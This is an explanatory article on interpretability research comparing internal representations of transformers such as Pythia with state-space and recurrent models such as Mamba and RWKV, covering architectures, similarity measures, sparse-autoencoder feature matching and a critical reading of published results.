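# Representational similarity between transformers and state-space or recurrent language models

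## The models compared and what counts as similarity

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw on earlier text. State-space and recurrent models instead keep a fixed-size set of numbers and update it as each piece of text arrives. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the best known of these models, partly to avoid the training computation that attention requires, which grows with the square of the text's length.

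Most of what researchers know about the internals of language models comes from transformers. How much of it applies to Mamba and related models depends on how similar their internals are to those of transformers, and "similar" can mean several things.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token. This vector has 768 numbers in the transformer Pythia-160M and the state-space model Mamba-130M, the small models used throughout this literature. Each of the model's stacked layers computes an update from the vectors and adds it back to them. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

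Both families have a residual stream of the same form, which makes it the natural place to compare them. The components inside their layers do not correspond as well. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out that a transformer's neurons have hardly any counterpart in Mamba, and when they correlated Pythia's neurons with Mamba's inner activations anyway, they found almost no similarity. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, a 2026 comparison of two transformers, two state-space models and a hybrid, uses the residual stream for the same reason. However, the residual stream holds a layer's output for each token, while the memory the layer reads from is stored elsewhere, so two models can have similar residual streams and still store information about earlier tokens in quite different ways.

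### One step of attention and one step of Mamba

At each token, an attention layer multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every token so far, turns the products into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Another matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. Pythia-160M has twelve of these attention heads running in parallel in each layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network that transforms each token's vector separately. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory.

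A Mamba block does both jobs at once. For the token at position t it goes through four steps:

1. Input projection: a learned matrix widens the residual vector from 768 numbers to 1,536 channels.
2. Short convolution: within each channel, the block mixes the current token's value with those of the three tokens before it and applies a smooth nonlinear function. Call the result cₜ.
3. State update: each channel has 16 numbers of state, and cₜ changes them.
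4. Read-out and gate: the block takes a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, multiplies it by a gate computed directly from the residual vector, and a last matrix maps the product back to 768 numbers for the residual stream.

The third step carries information over long distances. Each of the 16 numbers follows its own recurrence:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ cₜ, where aₜ = exp(Δₜ A) and bₜ = Bₜ (aₜ − 1) / A

Here A is a negative number learned in training and the same for all texts, while Δₜ (a positive step size) and Bₜ depend on the current token. If Δₜ is large, aₜ is close to zero and the block replaces the old state with the current token's contribution. If Δₜ is near zero, aₜ is near one and bₜ near zero, so the token barely changes the state. Gu and Dao show that with A = −1, Bₜ = 1 and a state of one number per channel, the formula becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ, where gₜ is between 0 and 1.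 This is the gate of classical recurrent networks.

This dependence on the token, which Gu and Dao call selection, set Mamba apart from earlier state-space models. They tested it on a task where a model must copy certain tokens spaced randomly among irrelevant ones. The Mamba architecture reached 99.8% accuracy with the selective layer and 56.4% with a non-selective one.

Writing out three steps from an empty state brings out the difference from attention:

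h₃ = a₃a₂b₁c₁ + a₃b₂c₂ + b₃c₃

The second and third tokens set the factors a₂ and a₃, which shrink the first token's share. In attention, the weight on the first token depends on the current token's query. Mamba's read-out weights also depend on the current token, so the product of read-out, decay and b₁ acts as an attention weight, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that describes Mamba as implicitly attending to previous tokens. But the read-out can use only what is still in the state, and how much of a token is kept is set before later tokens make clear whether that token matters.

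The other architectures sit between these two, or combine them:

| Architecture | What a layer keeps of the past | What a new token does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A key and a value for every token | Adds one more of each |
| Linear attention | One matrix per head | Adds the product of its key and value |
| Gated DeltaNet | One matrix per head | Fades the matrix, then overwrites what it held under the new key |
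| RWKV | Vectors; matrices in later versions | Fades the old contents and adds new ones |
| Mamba | 16 numbers per channel | Fades and adds by amounts that depend on the token |
| LSTM | Two vectors | Fades and adds by amounts that depend on the token and the previous state |
| Hybrid | A fixed-size state in some layers, keys and values in others | Updates both |

Linear attention drops the normalising step that makes attention weights sum to one. The sum over past tokens then reduces to one matrix that the layer can update in place. Unlike the models in the rows above it, the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from the 1990s, has gates that depend on its own previous state. Its update is therefore not linear in that state and cannot be unrolled into a sum like the one for h₃. Mamba, linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and recent RWKV versions can be unrolled this way, which is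 why they are commonly called linear RNNs.

Hybrid models vary in how much attention they use. *Zamba*, by Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, describes a 7-billion-parameter model with a Mamba backbone and a single shared attention module. Jamba2, the hybrid in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), alternates Mamba and transformer layers.

### How much each model stores

Mamba-130M has 24 layers, an inner width of 1,536 and a state size of 16, according to the configuration file of a fine-tuned copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Its state therefore has 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers, regardless of the text's length. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and a width of 768, according to the Hugging Face model card *pythia 160m seed1*. Each token adds one key and one value per layer, so the model's store grows by 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token.

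Mamba-130M's state and Pythia-160M's store contain equally many numbers at 32 tokens, about two sentences. Mamba's state is larger for shorter texts. At 2,048 tokens, the text length used to train both models, Pythia's store has 37.7 million numbers, 64 times as many as Mamba's state, which works out to 288 numbers per token. Software that runs Mamba, such as EasyDeL, also keeps the recent inputs to the short convolution. Including them adds 24 × 1,536 × 4 = 147,456 numbers to Mamba's total, so the two sizes are equal at 40 tokens instead of 32.

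In the layout that vLLM's *mamba utils* uses, the state of linear attention is heads × head size × head size in each layer. A linear-attention model with Pythia-160M's dimensions would hold 12 × 12 × 64 × 64 numbers across all 12 layers, which is again 589,824.

These are counts of numbers, and they are a weak guide to how much information a trained model stores in them. They still matter for interpreting the experiments. On short sentences, Mamba doesn't have to discard anything, so differences due to its fixed-size state, which has provable limits, may appear only in longer texts.

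### Features, order and mechanism

Two models can have similar features, for example if a direction in Mamba's residual stream and one in Pythia's respond to the same French passages. Their layers can follow a similar order, if both models detect punctuation and word endings in early layers and subject matter in late ones. They can also share a mechanism, if both go through the same steps to repeat a name from earlier in the prompt.

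Two models can easily have similar representations but compute them differently. A transformer might use attention to retrieve a name from earlier in the text when it is needed, while Mamba carries the name in its state from its first appearance. Both could still end up representing the name with matching directions at matching depths. Measuring only the residual stream would then make the models look the same and miss the difference in mechanism that tracing the computation would reveal.

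Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar to each other. It can establish a general resemblance, but *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) argues that it cannot identify the token patterns or concepts behind that resemblance. Sparse autoencoders split activations into separate features, which researchers can match one by one between models, recording the layers where they occur. Neither method shows how a model computes the representations being compared.

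The universality hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues credit to Olah and colleagues (2020), holds that different networks learn similar features and similar circuits (the connected computations that build one feature from others) when they are trained on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues distinguish versions of the hypothesis for similarity across training runs, model sizes, architectures, and languages or kinds of data. They expected similarity across architectures to fall "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum" between identical and unrelated networks.

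In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as networks scale up, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. The usual explanations are shared data, scale and training objectives. If the hypothesis is right, a large Mamba and a large transformer should be more alike than a small Mamba and a small transformer.

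Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the image and text comparison on 204 pairs of models and corrected the scores for effects of model size. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures whether two models place the same inputs close together, stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the convergence is local, meaning that models converge on which inputs lie near each other. Because a correlation of 0.45 remains, the global version of the hypothesis looks much weaker but perhaps not refuted. The language models in their test were all transformers, which leaves the prediction about Mamba open.

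### Linear probes and causal interventions

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The researcher keeps the model frozen, collects its activations for inputs with known labels (such as positive and negative reviews), and trains a linear classifier on them, which is a weighted sum with a threshold. High accuracy on new inputs means that the activations contain the property in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. Failure is even harder to interpret, because the property may be elsewhere or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that probes on the raw final state of a pretrained Mamba predicted only the majority class, with a correlation of exactly zero between prediction and truth in three runs. However, Mamba never passes on the raw state without first applying the read-out and the gate. The result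 shows that the raw state is a poor place to probe, but it is little evidence that the model lacks the information.

A causal intervention, also called patching, tests whether the model uses an activation. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Poland is", then repeats the first run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the second. If the answer changes from Paris to Warsaw, that activation carried information about the country. Repeating this for every layer and token position shows where the relevant information travels. Patching can miss an important activation if a second pathway makes up for the replaced one, and a transplanted activation may put the network into a condition that no real text produces. Comparing architectures is more complicated because a researcher can swap a transformer's stored entries for a single token,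 whereas Mamba's state blends all earlier tokens, so swapping it replaces the whole past at once.

### Why Pythia and Mamba are the usual pair

An ideal comparison would vary the architecture and hold everything else constant. Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI, and the original Mamba models come close. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with the same tokenizer as Pythia, on the same dataset (the Pile, a large open collection of text), for the same 300 billion tokens. Because the tokenizer is the same, a researcher can compare the two models' vectors position by position. The smallest Mamba, with 130 million parameters, has the same residual width as Pythia-160M but twice the layers. According to the README in the *Mamba* GitHub repository, two Mamba blocks stand in for one transformer layer, which contains both attention and a feed-forward network. Wang and colleagues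 attribute most of the difference in parameter count to Pythia's use of separate tables for reading tokens in and writing them out.

Mamba and Pythia are less evenly matched in skill. On held-out text from the Pile, Gu and Dao report a perplexity of 10.56 for Mamba-130M and 29.64 for Pythia-160M. (Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely next tokens the model's uncertainty amounts to, so lower is better.) Pythia-410M, at 9.95, is a closer match to the smallest Mamba. At 2.8 billion parameters the gap nearly closes, with Mamba at 6.22 and Pythia at 6.73. A difference between the two small models may therefore arise because one is the better language model, and a result that holds at 2.8 billion parameters is stronger evidence about architecture than the same result in the smallest models.

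### A floor and a ceiling for every score

Unrelated models generally do not score zero on similarity measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap, for example, is the share of an input's k closest other inputs in model A that are also among its k closest in model B. If the models are unrelated, the k neighbours in B are a random draw from the other n − 1 of the n inputs, so the expected overlap is k / (n − 1). With the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

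The floor for CKA, meaning the score it gives unrelated representations, can be far higher. Gröger and colleagues show that it grows with the width of the vectors divided by the number of inputs. A short calculation for independent random vectors of width d over n inputs gives a score near d / (n + d), or about 0.43 for 768-number vectors and 1,024 inputs. Activations in trained models concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers the floor, but an uncorrected CKA of 0.5 on a small sample could still reflect very little real similarity.

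Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also raises the score expected by chance. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have 12 × 24 = 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores is well above the average one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its vector for one text is paired with the other model's vector for a different text, and repeating the entire analysis, including the search, about 200 times. The score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero. This shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable, and neighbouring tokens from one document are not, so a careful analysis of language models has to restrict the shuffling to account for such groups.

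A low similarity score can still be well above chance. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares Mamba with four transformers at the final layer. The average match rate between nearest neighbours is 0.230 for pairs that include Mamba and 0.388 for pairs of transformers. The chance rate is 0.0063, so these rates are about 37 and 62 times chance, respectively.

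The scale also needs an upper reference, because even two models with the same architecture do not match perfectly. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order, so a different random seed yields a somewhat different model. The similarity between two such models is the seed ceiling. Wang and colleagues matched features by how closely their activations correlate across a million tokens, and found an average best match of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models from different seeds, and 0.81 between two feature dictionaries from the same Pythia model. On this measure, changing the architecture lowered similarity by 0.02 more than changing the seed.

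Measuring such a ceiling requires copies of the model trained from different seeds. Pythia has nine additional seeds for each size from 14 to 410 million parameters, but not for the larger sizes, where Mamba and Pythia perform most similarly. A ceiling measured on Pythia also may not apply to Mamba, because two Mamba models trained from different seeds might agree with each other more or less than two Pythia models do.

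## Sparse features in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M

The residual vectors of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M have the same length, but a given coordinate in one model has no special relation to the same coordinate in the other. Comparing what the models represent requires units that exist in both. Transformer neurons have hardly any counterpart in Mamba, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which extract features from any model's residual stream in the same way.

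### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model appears to represent many more properties of text than its activation vectors have dimensions. It can do this by giving the properties overlapping directions, which causes little confusion as long as only a few of them are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate these properties by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

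The SAEs in this study have 24,576 features each, or 32 for every number in the residual vector. An encoder first computes how strongly each feature is active for a vector x, and a decoder then rebuilds x from the active features:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f₂₄₅₇₆(x) d₂₄₅₇₆

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned number, and dᵢ the feature's direction in the residual stream. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

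loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to total feature activation and so pushes most features to zero on most tokens. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Wang and colleagues used 0.0002 in their main experiment.

Suppose an SAE has two features and receives the input x = (2, 0.3). Feature 1 has encoder weights (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1), both have a bias of −0.5, and each feature's decoder direction equals its encoder weights. Feature 1's activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Feature 2 gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which loses the small second number but keeps total activation lower. Real SAEs make the same tradeoff, which is one way they lose weak features.

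The SAE learns features without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

### Matching features by correlation

Wang and colleagues trained one SAE after each of Pythia's 12 layers and one after each of Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how strongly every feature fired on every token. The two models share a tokenizer, so each feature yields a list of a million numbers that lines up with the lists from the other model. For a Pythia feature with activations pₜ and a Mamba feature with activations mₜ, the Pearson correlation is

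r = Σ (pₜ − p̄)(mₜ − m̄) / √( Σ (pₜ − p̄)² × Σ (mₜ − m̄)² )

where p̄ and m̄ are averages over all tokens. It equals 1 if the two features rise and fall in exact proportion and is near 0 if they are unrelated. For each Pythia feature, the researchers computed r with all 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 Mamba features and kept the highest value, which they call the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation.

Suppose the text is "She lives in Paris in May" and a Pythia feature fires on the word "in", more strongly before a place than before a time. Mamba offers three candidates (all the activations are invented):

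| Feature | She | lives | in | Paris | in | May | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia feature | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mamba A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mamba B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Mamba C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

The Pythia feature has an average of 1, and its squared deviations sum to 14. Mamba feature B has an average of 0.5, its squared deviations sum to 7.5, and the products of the two features' deviations sum to 9. Their correlation is therefore 9 / √(14 × 7.5) = 0.88, the highest of any Mamba feature, so B is the match. Feature A fires on exactly the same two words as the Pythia feature, and its correlation is lower only because it fires more strongly on the word where the Pythia feature fires more weakly. Wang and colleagues print a matched pair much like this one, in which the Pythia feature responds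 to "in" before a location and the Mamba feature responds to "in" before a time or a location.

The same search between Pythia-160M and a copy trained from a different random seed gives the seed ceiling. The researchers also needed a ceiling for the SAEs, because each of the 36 SAEs has its own random initialization and together they have about 1.4 billion weights, nearly five times as many as the two language models combined. They therefore trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model and matched its features with those of the first set.

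### The averages in the two versions of the paper

The averages of 0.74 across architectures, 0.76 across seeds and 0.81 across SAEs of one model come from the first version of the paper, for which Wang and colleagues took their million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of general web text. For the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they made SlimPajama the main corpus and moved OpenWebText to an appendix. The corresponding averages on SlimPajama are 0.681, 0.725 and 0.806.

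The order is the same in both versions, but changing the architecture as well as the seed lowers the average similarity by 0.044 on SlimPajama and 0.02 on OpenWebText. Both drops are small compared with how far the similarity is above chance. The ICLR version includes a baseline of random SAEs with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the Mamba SAEs. Over sixteen repetitions, the 99th percentile of the baseline's average similarity was 0.196.

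The correlations are unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. More than 25% of Pythia's features correlate above 0.95 with a Mamba feature (over 30% in the first version), and more than 55% correlate above 0.7.

Neurons match less well than SAE features, but the first version of the paper went too far in reporting almost no similarity. The ICLR version reports an average similarity of 0.291 for neurons, against 0.078 for a random baseline, with fewer than 15% of neurons above 0.4. A neuron also has fewer candidates for a good match, because a Mamba block has 1,536 channels and each SAE has 24,576 features.

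A group of features that exist only in Pythia can go unnoticed in an average. To look for such a group, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia feature's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the reseeded Pythia. On SlimPajama, 90% of the differences lie between −0.23 and 0.07, and more than 60% are within 0.05 of zero. On OpenWebText, 90% lie between −0.22 and 0.14. Wang and colleagues take the near-zero differences as a sign that most features are common to both architectures.

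That seems right for the 60%. But the average difference over all features is −0.044, so if those 60% average out to zero, the other 40% fall short by about 0.11 on average. And if the 90% range cuts off equal tails, some 15,000 of Pythia's 294,912 features have a match in Mamba that is more than 0.23 worse than their match in another Pythia. These features would be a natural place to look for things that attention represents and a fixed-size state does not, but Wang and colleagues do not describe them as a group. Part of the tail must also be noise, because every difference subtracts one imperfect match from another. A third Pythia seed would show how wide the distribution is when the architecture stays the same, and EleutherAI has released enough reseeded copies to check.

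### Matched features sit at matching depths

Wang and colleagues found that the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer l is most often near layer 2l in Mamba. Pythia's last layer is an exception, which they tentatively attribute to a poorer SAE there. They interpret the result as support for the conjecture that language models share a general structure, stretched or compressed to fit each model's number of layers.

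A more mundane explanation may be that layers in the two models correspond by number of operations rather than by share of total depth. Two Mamba blocks stand in for one transformer layer, so l layers of Pythia and 2l blocks of Mamba perform about the same number of operations. Because Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, both explanations predict the same correspondence, and comparing these two models cannot distinguish them.

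Searching in the other direction, from each Mamba feature to its best match in Pythia, shows that Mamba lags slightly. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, and its first seven, rather than the six expected from strict proportion, match Pythia's first three. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba devotes a larger share of its layers to simple features. A Mamba block can compute less than a full transformer layer, so Mamba may well need an extra block or so to process individual words, but no one has tested this explanation.

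### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues read through matched feature pairs by hand and found that those with correlations near 1 were nearly all about single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit, a prefix or a particular word. Pairs that shared a more abstract theme mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. In pairs below about 0.2, the features themselves usually made no sense to a reader.

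OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then scored the complexity of features based on the ten passages where each fired most strongly. A feature for the token "(" gets the lowest score, and one that fires on a unifying theme in varied contexts gets a high one. A feature's best correlation falls as its complexity rises, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia seeds. It also falls from Pythia's early layers to its late ones.

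The scores are rough. GPT-4o's complexity ratings accounted for 29% of the variance in human experts' ratings of 64 features. Its ratings of whether a feature responds to one consistent thing accounted for 17% of the variance on 32 features. The paper also lists one pair of feature numbers both under the theme "concept of being" and among its examples of uninterpretable pairs, though this may be a labelling error.

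The trend is still plausible, as the invented example above suggests. Two features for the same abstract theme can activate in the same places but differ in which passages activate them most strongly, and this lowers their Pearson correlation. A low score can therefore mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that its version of the feature responds most strongly to different passages. Wang and colleagues say that, because of this ambiguity, they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. Their title result, that most features are similar, rests on the high scores, and the low scores don't settle whether the remaining features are shared.

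### Larger models, other settings and RWKV

The ICLR appendix has the same three averages for seven variations on the main experiment. The last column below is the seed ceiling minus the score between Pythia and Mamba.

| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to another Pythia | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (SlimPajama) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
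| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many SAE features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Program code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 2.8-billion-parameter models | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

(A top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and needs no L1 penalty.) The gap is small but positive every time, which is decent evidence that it is real. The architecture may not account for all of it, because Pythia-160M is a much weaker language model than Mamba-130M. The value of 0.806 for code equals the SlimPajama value to three decimals, so the researchers may have reused it instead of measuring it again.

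The comparison at 2.8 billion parameters is the most informative, because Mamba and Pythia are much closer in skill there than at the smallest size, though Mamba is still the better model. A second training run lowers the score by 0.031 from the SAE ceiling, and the change of architecture lowers it by another 0.055, the largest architecture gap at any size. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that larger models grow more alike, and the score between Pythia and Mamba does rise, from 0.681 at the smallest size to 0.792. But the seed ceiling, which is the score between two Pythias, rises too. The Pythia-Mamba score is about 94% of that ceiling at both sizes, so the larger models are all easier to match, but Mamba is no closer to Pythia in relative terms. Wang and colleagues do not report the dictionary size or the choice of layers for the 2.8-billion models, so some of the rise may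 come from the SAEs.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, a recurrent model of a different design. The average correlation is 0.61 when Pythia's features are matched to RWKV's and 0.49 in the other direction. Between RWKV and Mamba, it is 0.55 starting from RWKV and 0.71 starting from Mamba. In the first version of the paper, they describe their conclusions as nearly applicable to RWKV, suggest that SAE training might explain the lower scores, and decline to claim that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is.

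The caution is justified, but 0.49 is far below the numbers for Mamba. RWKV's features match poorly with those in both of the other models, while the other models' features match reasonably well with those in RWKV. This could be because the RWKV dictionary contains many junk features or because RWKV has many features that the other models lack. A second set of SAEs on RWKV would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

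The quality of an SAE can matter this much. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features between transformers and then discarded doubtful pairs. They kept 20 to 30% of the pairs when they used public SAEs, including some that EleutherAI had trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2 to 4% when they used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens.

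### How much of the match comes for free

Each Pythia feature is matched against 589,824 candidates in Mamba but only 294,912 in the reseeded Pythia. The larger pool favours Mamba relative to the seed ceiling, so the measured gap is probably too small. The extra candidates are partly redundant, since a feature that stays in the residual stream appears in the SAEs of several neighbouring layers. But each SAE learns a slightly different version of the feature, which increases the chance of a close match.

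The reverse search should remove this advantage, because it matches each Mamba feature against only Pythia's 294,912 features. Its average is higher, at 0.74 against 0.68. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features. That is reasonable, but it means the two directions average over different kinds of features and cannot correct one another. The reverse score also has no ceiling, since that would require a second Mamba trained from another seed. A direct check would use every second Mamba layer and change nothing else. Without that check, the row with twice as many SAE features gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Doubling the dictionaries raised the score between Pythia and Mamba by 0.020 and the seed ceiling by 0.008. If the extra Mamba layers have a similar effect, the true gap in the main experiment is nearer 0.06 than 0.04.

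A more serious worry is that simple features could match just because both models receive the same tokens. Each model's residual stream starts out as a vector that identifies the current token, so an SAE on either model can easily find a feature for the comma. The two comma features will then correlate almost perfectly, even if the layers above have learned nothing in common.

Wang and colleagues did not train SAEs on a network with random weights, which would measure how much of the 0.681 arises without training. Their baseline puts random features in the SAE but leaves the language model unchanged, so it shows only that 0.681 is far above what the search would find by chance. Lan and colleagues give a reason to expect that a substantial share arises without training. They randomised all of Pythia-70M's weights except the token embeddings and trained SAEs on the result. These SAEs explained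 71% of the variance in the activations on average, against 75% for SAEs on the trained model. The randomised network evidently has enough structure for an SAE to work with, and much of that structure must be token identity.

The quarter of Pythia's features with correlations above 0.95 are weak evidence of convergence. Features in the middle of the range are stronger evidence because they are about phrases and themes, which an untrained Mamba would not be expected to match. Wang and colleagues report scores by complexity, and in those scores the similarity between Pythia and Mamba follows the similarity between two Pythia seeds. An untrained baseline would weaken this result much less than it would weaken the overall average.

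Counting partners is also lenient because several Pythia features can be matched to the same Mamba feature. In their comparisons of transformers, Lan and colleagues removed such many-to-one pairs, along with pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation or spaces and pairs that had no strongest token in common. About 20% of pairs typically remained. This figure does not carry over directly to Mamba, because the filter deliberately removes many of the simple features that match best. But it does show that the share of features with a counterpart depends heavily on how strict the matching is, even for two transformers from the same family.

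### What the dictionaries may leave out

SAEs recover only some of a model's features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare or subtle features SAEs miss might be the ones that differ between the two models. The L1 penalty makes this more likely, because an SAE can drop a weak or seldom active feature with little harm to its reconstruction. If attention and a fixed-size state lead to different features, the differences would most likely involve properties that depend on exact details from far back in the text. Such properties are probably rarer than the features for words and phrases that make up most of an SAE's dictionary.

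Analyzing the residual stream also leaves out the state that Mamba carries forward. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to recurrent state, but transformers have nothing of the same shape to compare it with. To study how the models compute, Wang and colleagues used causal interventions on one task, completing repeated patterns.

One objection from work on transformers does not apply here. The post *Features of SAEs are universal*, by an independent researcher on the discussion site LessWrong, describes nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. The decoder directions of their SAEs had average best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, yet an SAE from one seed reconstructed most of another seed's internal activations worse than a constant guess would. After the researcher rotated one model's activations to fit the other's, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of their variance. (A random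 rotation ought to spoil the match between decoder directions too, so the high cosines need some separate explanation, perhaps a common starting point for the SAEs.)

Wang and colleagues match features by how their activations correlate over tokens, which does not change if a model's activation space is rotated. They never apply one model's SAE to another model or compare feature directions. "The same feature" therefore means only that two features fire on the same tokens to a similar degree. Matched features may still be arranged differently relative to one another in each model. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation around 0.6 could still score 0.03 on a measure of whether the two sets of directions line up after a linear transformation.

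### The claim that 99.98% of Mamba's features align

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion using a different measure. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia, using one SAE per model, from a layer near the middle, and recording only whether each feature was active on a token. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

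Jaccard similarity ignores activation strength. In the example with "She lives in Paris in May", Mamba A would score 1 and Mamba B 0.5, whereas correlation ranks Mamba B higher. Jaccard similarity is arguably better for testing whether two models have a feature for the same theme, since the features can match even if their activation strengths differ. One weakness is that it counts any activation above zero, however faint.

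Each of the 12,288 Mamba features has a best score between 0.2343 and 0.4116. Nagaraj and colleagues call a feature aligned if this score is above 0.35, which is true of 12,285 features (99.98%). Of the other three, two score between 0.28 and 0.35 and one scores below 0.25.

They acknowledge that they drew these thresholds from the observed range, and they call them descriptive. The percentage therefore shows only that nearly all the scores are close together, not that they are high. Even at the highest score in the study, 0.41, the two features disagree on 59% of the tokens where either is active. With a modest threshold of 0.5, no features would have counted as aligned.

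The scores may also be no higher than chance. If two unrelated features fire on shares p and q of the tokens, their expected Jaccard similarity is pq / (p + q − pq). For two sparse features that each fire on 1% of tokens, this is about 0.005, so a score of 0.38 would be far above chance. But if a Mamba feature fires on 38% of tokens and some Pythia feature fires on nearly all of them, the expected similarity is already about 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues trained the Mamba SAE themselves and don't report how sparse it is or how well it reconstructs the activations, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

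The band is so narrow that the second case, or a processing error, is a real possibility. An SAE on a middle layer should have at least a few features for single tokens, and these should overlap almost completely with their counterparts in Pythia. In the study by Wang and colleagues, more than a quarter of features have a correlation above 0.95. Here, none of the 12,288 features has an overlap above 0.42.

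Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that future work sample random pairs of features to find the chance level. Random pairs would underestimate it, since each reported score is the best of 32,768. The shuffling test of Gröger and colleagues, applied to whole documents, would give a better estimate. The reseeded copies of Pythia-70M could provide a ceiling for the scores.

Other choices make the comparison harder to interpret. Pythia's SAE came from a public library and has 32,768 features, while Mamba's has 12,288, so each Mamba feature had many possible matches. Pythia-70M is also the smaller model. The layers do not quite correspond either if their labels count from zero, as is usual in these software libraries. The activations would then come from the thirteenth of Mamba's 24 layers (54% of the way through) and the fourth of Pythia's six (67%).

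The study supports only a modest claim, that in one middle layer every Mamba feature has some Pythia feature that fires with it on 23% to 41% of the tokens where either fires. This is compatible with the broad similarity that Wang and colleagues found, but adds little to it until there is a baseline for comparison.

Of the three leftover features, one fires on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles and another on the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues propose that Mamba uses such features as signals to reset its state, because it has no attention to keep track of position in a document. They did not intervene on the features or examine the state, so this remains a guess. Transformers may well have features for headings too.

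They examine the third, feature 4454, most closely. Its strongest contexts include a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in a Spanish film title, and they report that it also fires on times in tables. In the contexts they print, the closest Pythia feature fires only on the line break after "5:00" in a table. They interpret this to mean that Mamba's fixed-size state makes it combine unrelated formatting quirks in one feature, while attention allows Pythia to separate them.

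A dictionary with fewer than half as many entries would produce the same contrast even if the architecture played no part, because an SAE with too few features has to combine several into one. Nagaraj and colleagues recognise this and present cramming as a hypothesis. They argue that the confusions look too orderly to come from a small dictionary, but this is hard to judge from a single worked case. Training a Mamba SAE with 32,768 features on the same layer would be an easy way to test whether the slashes, hyphens and capitals separate into different features.

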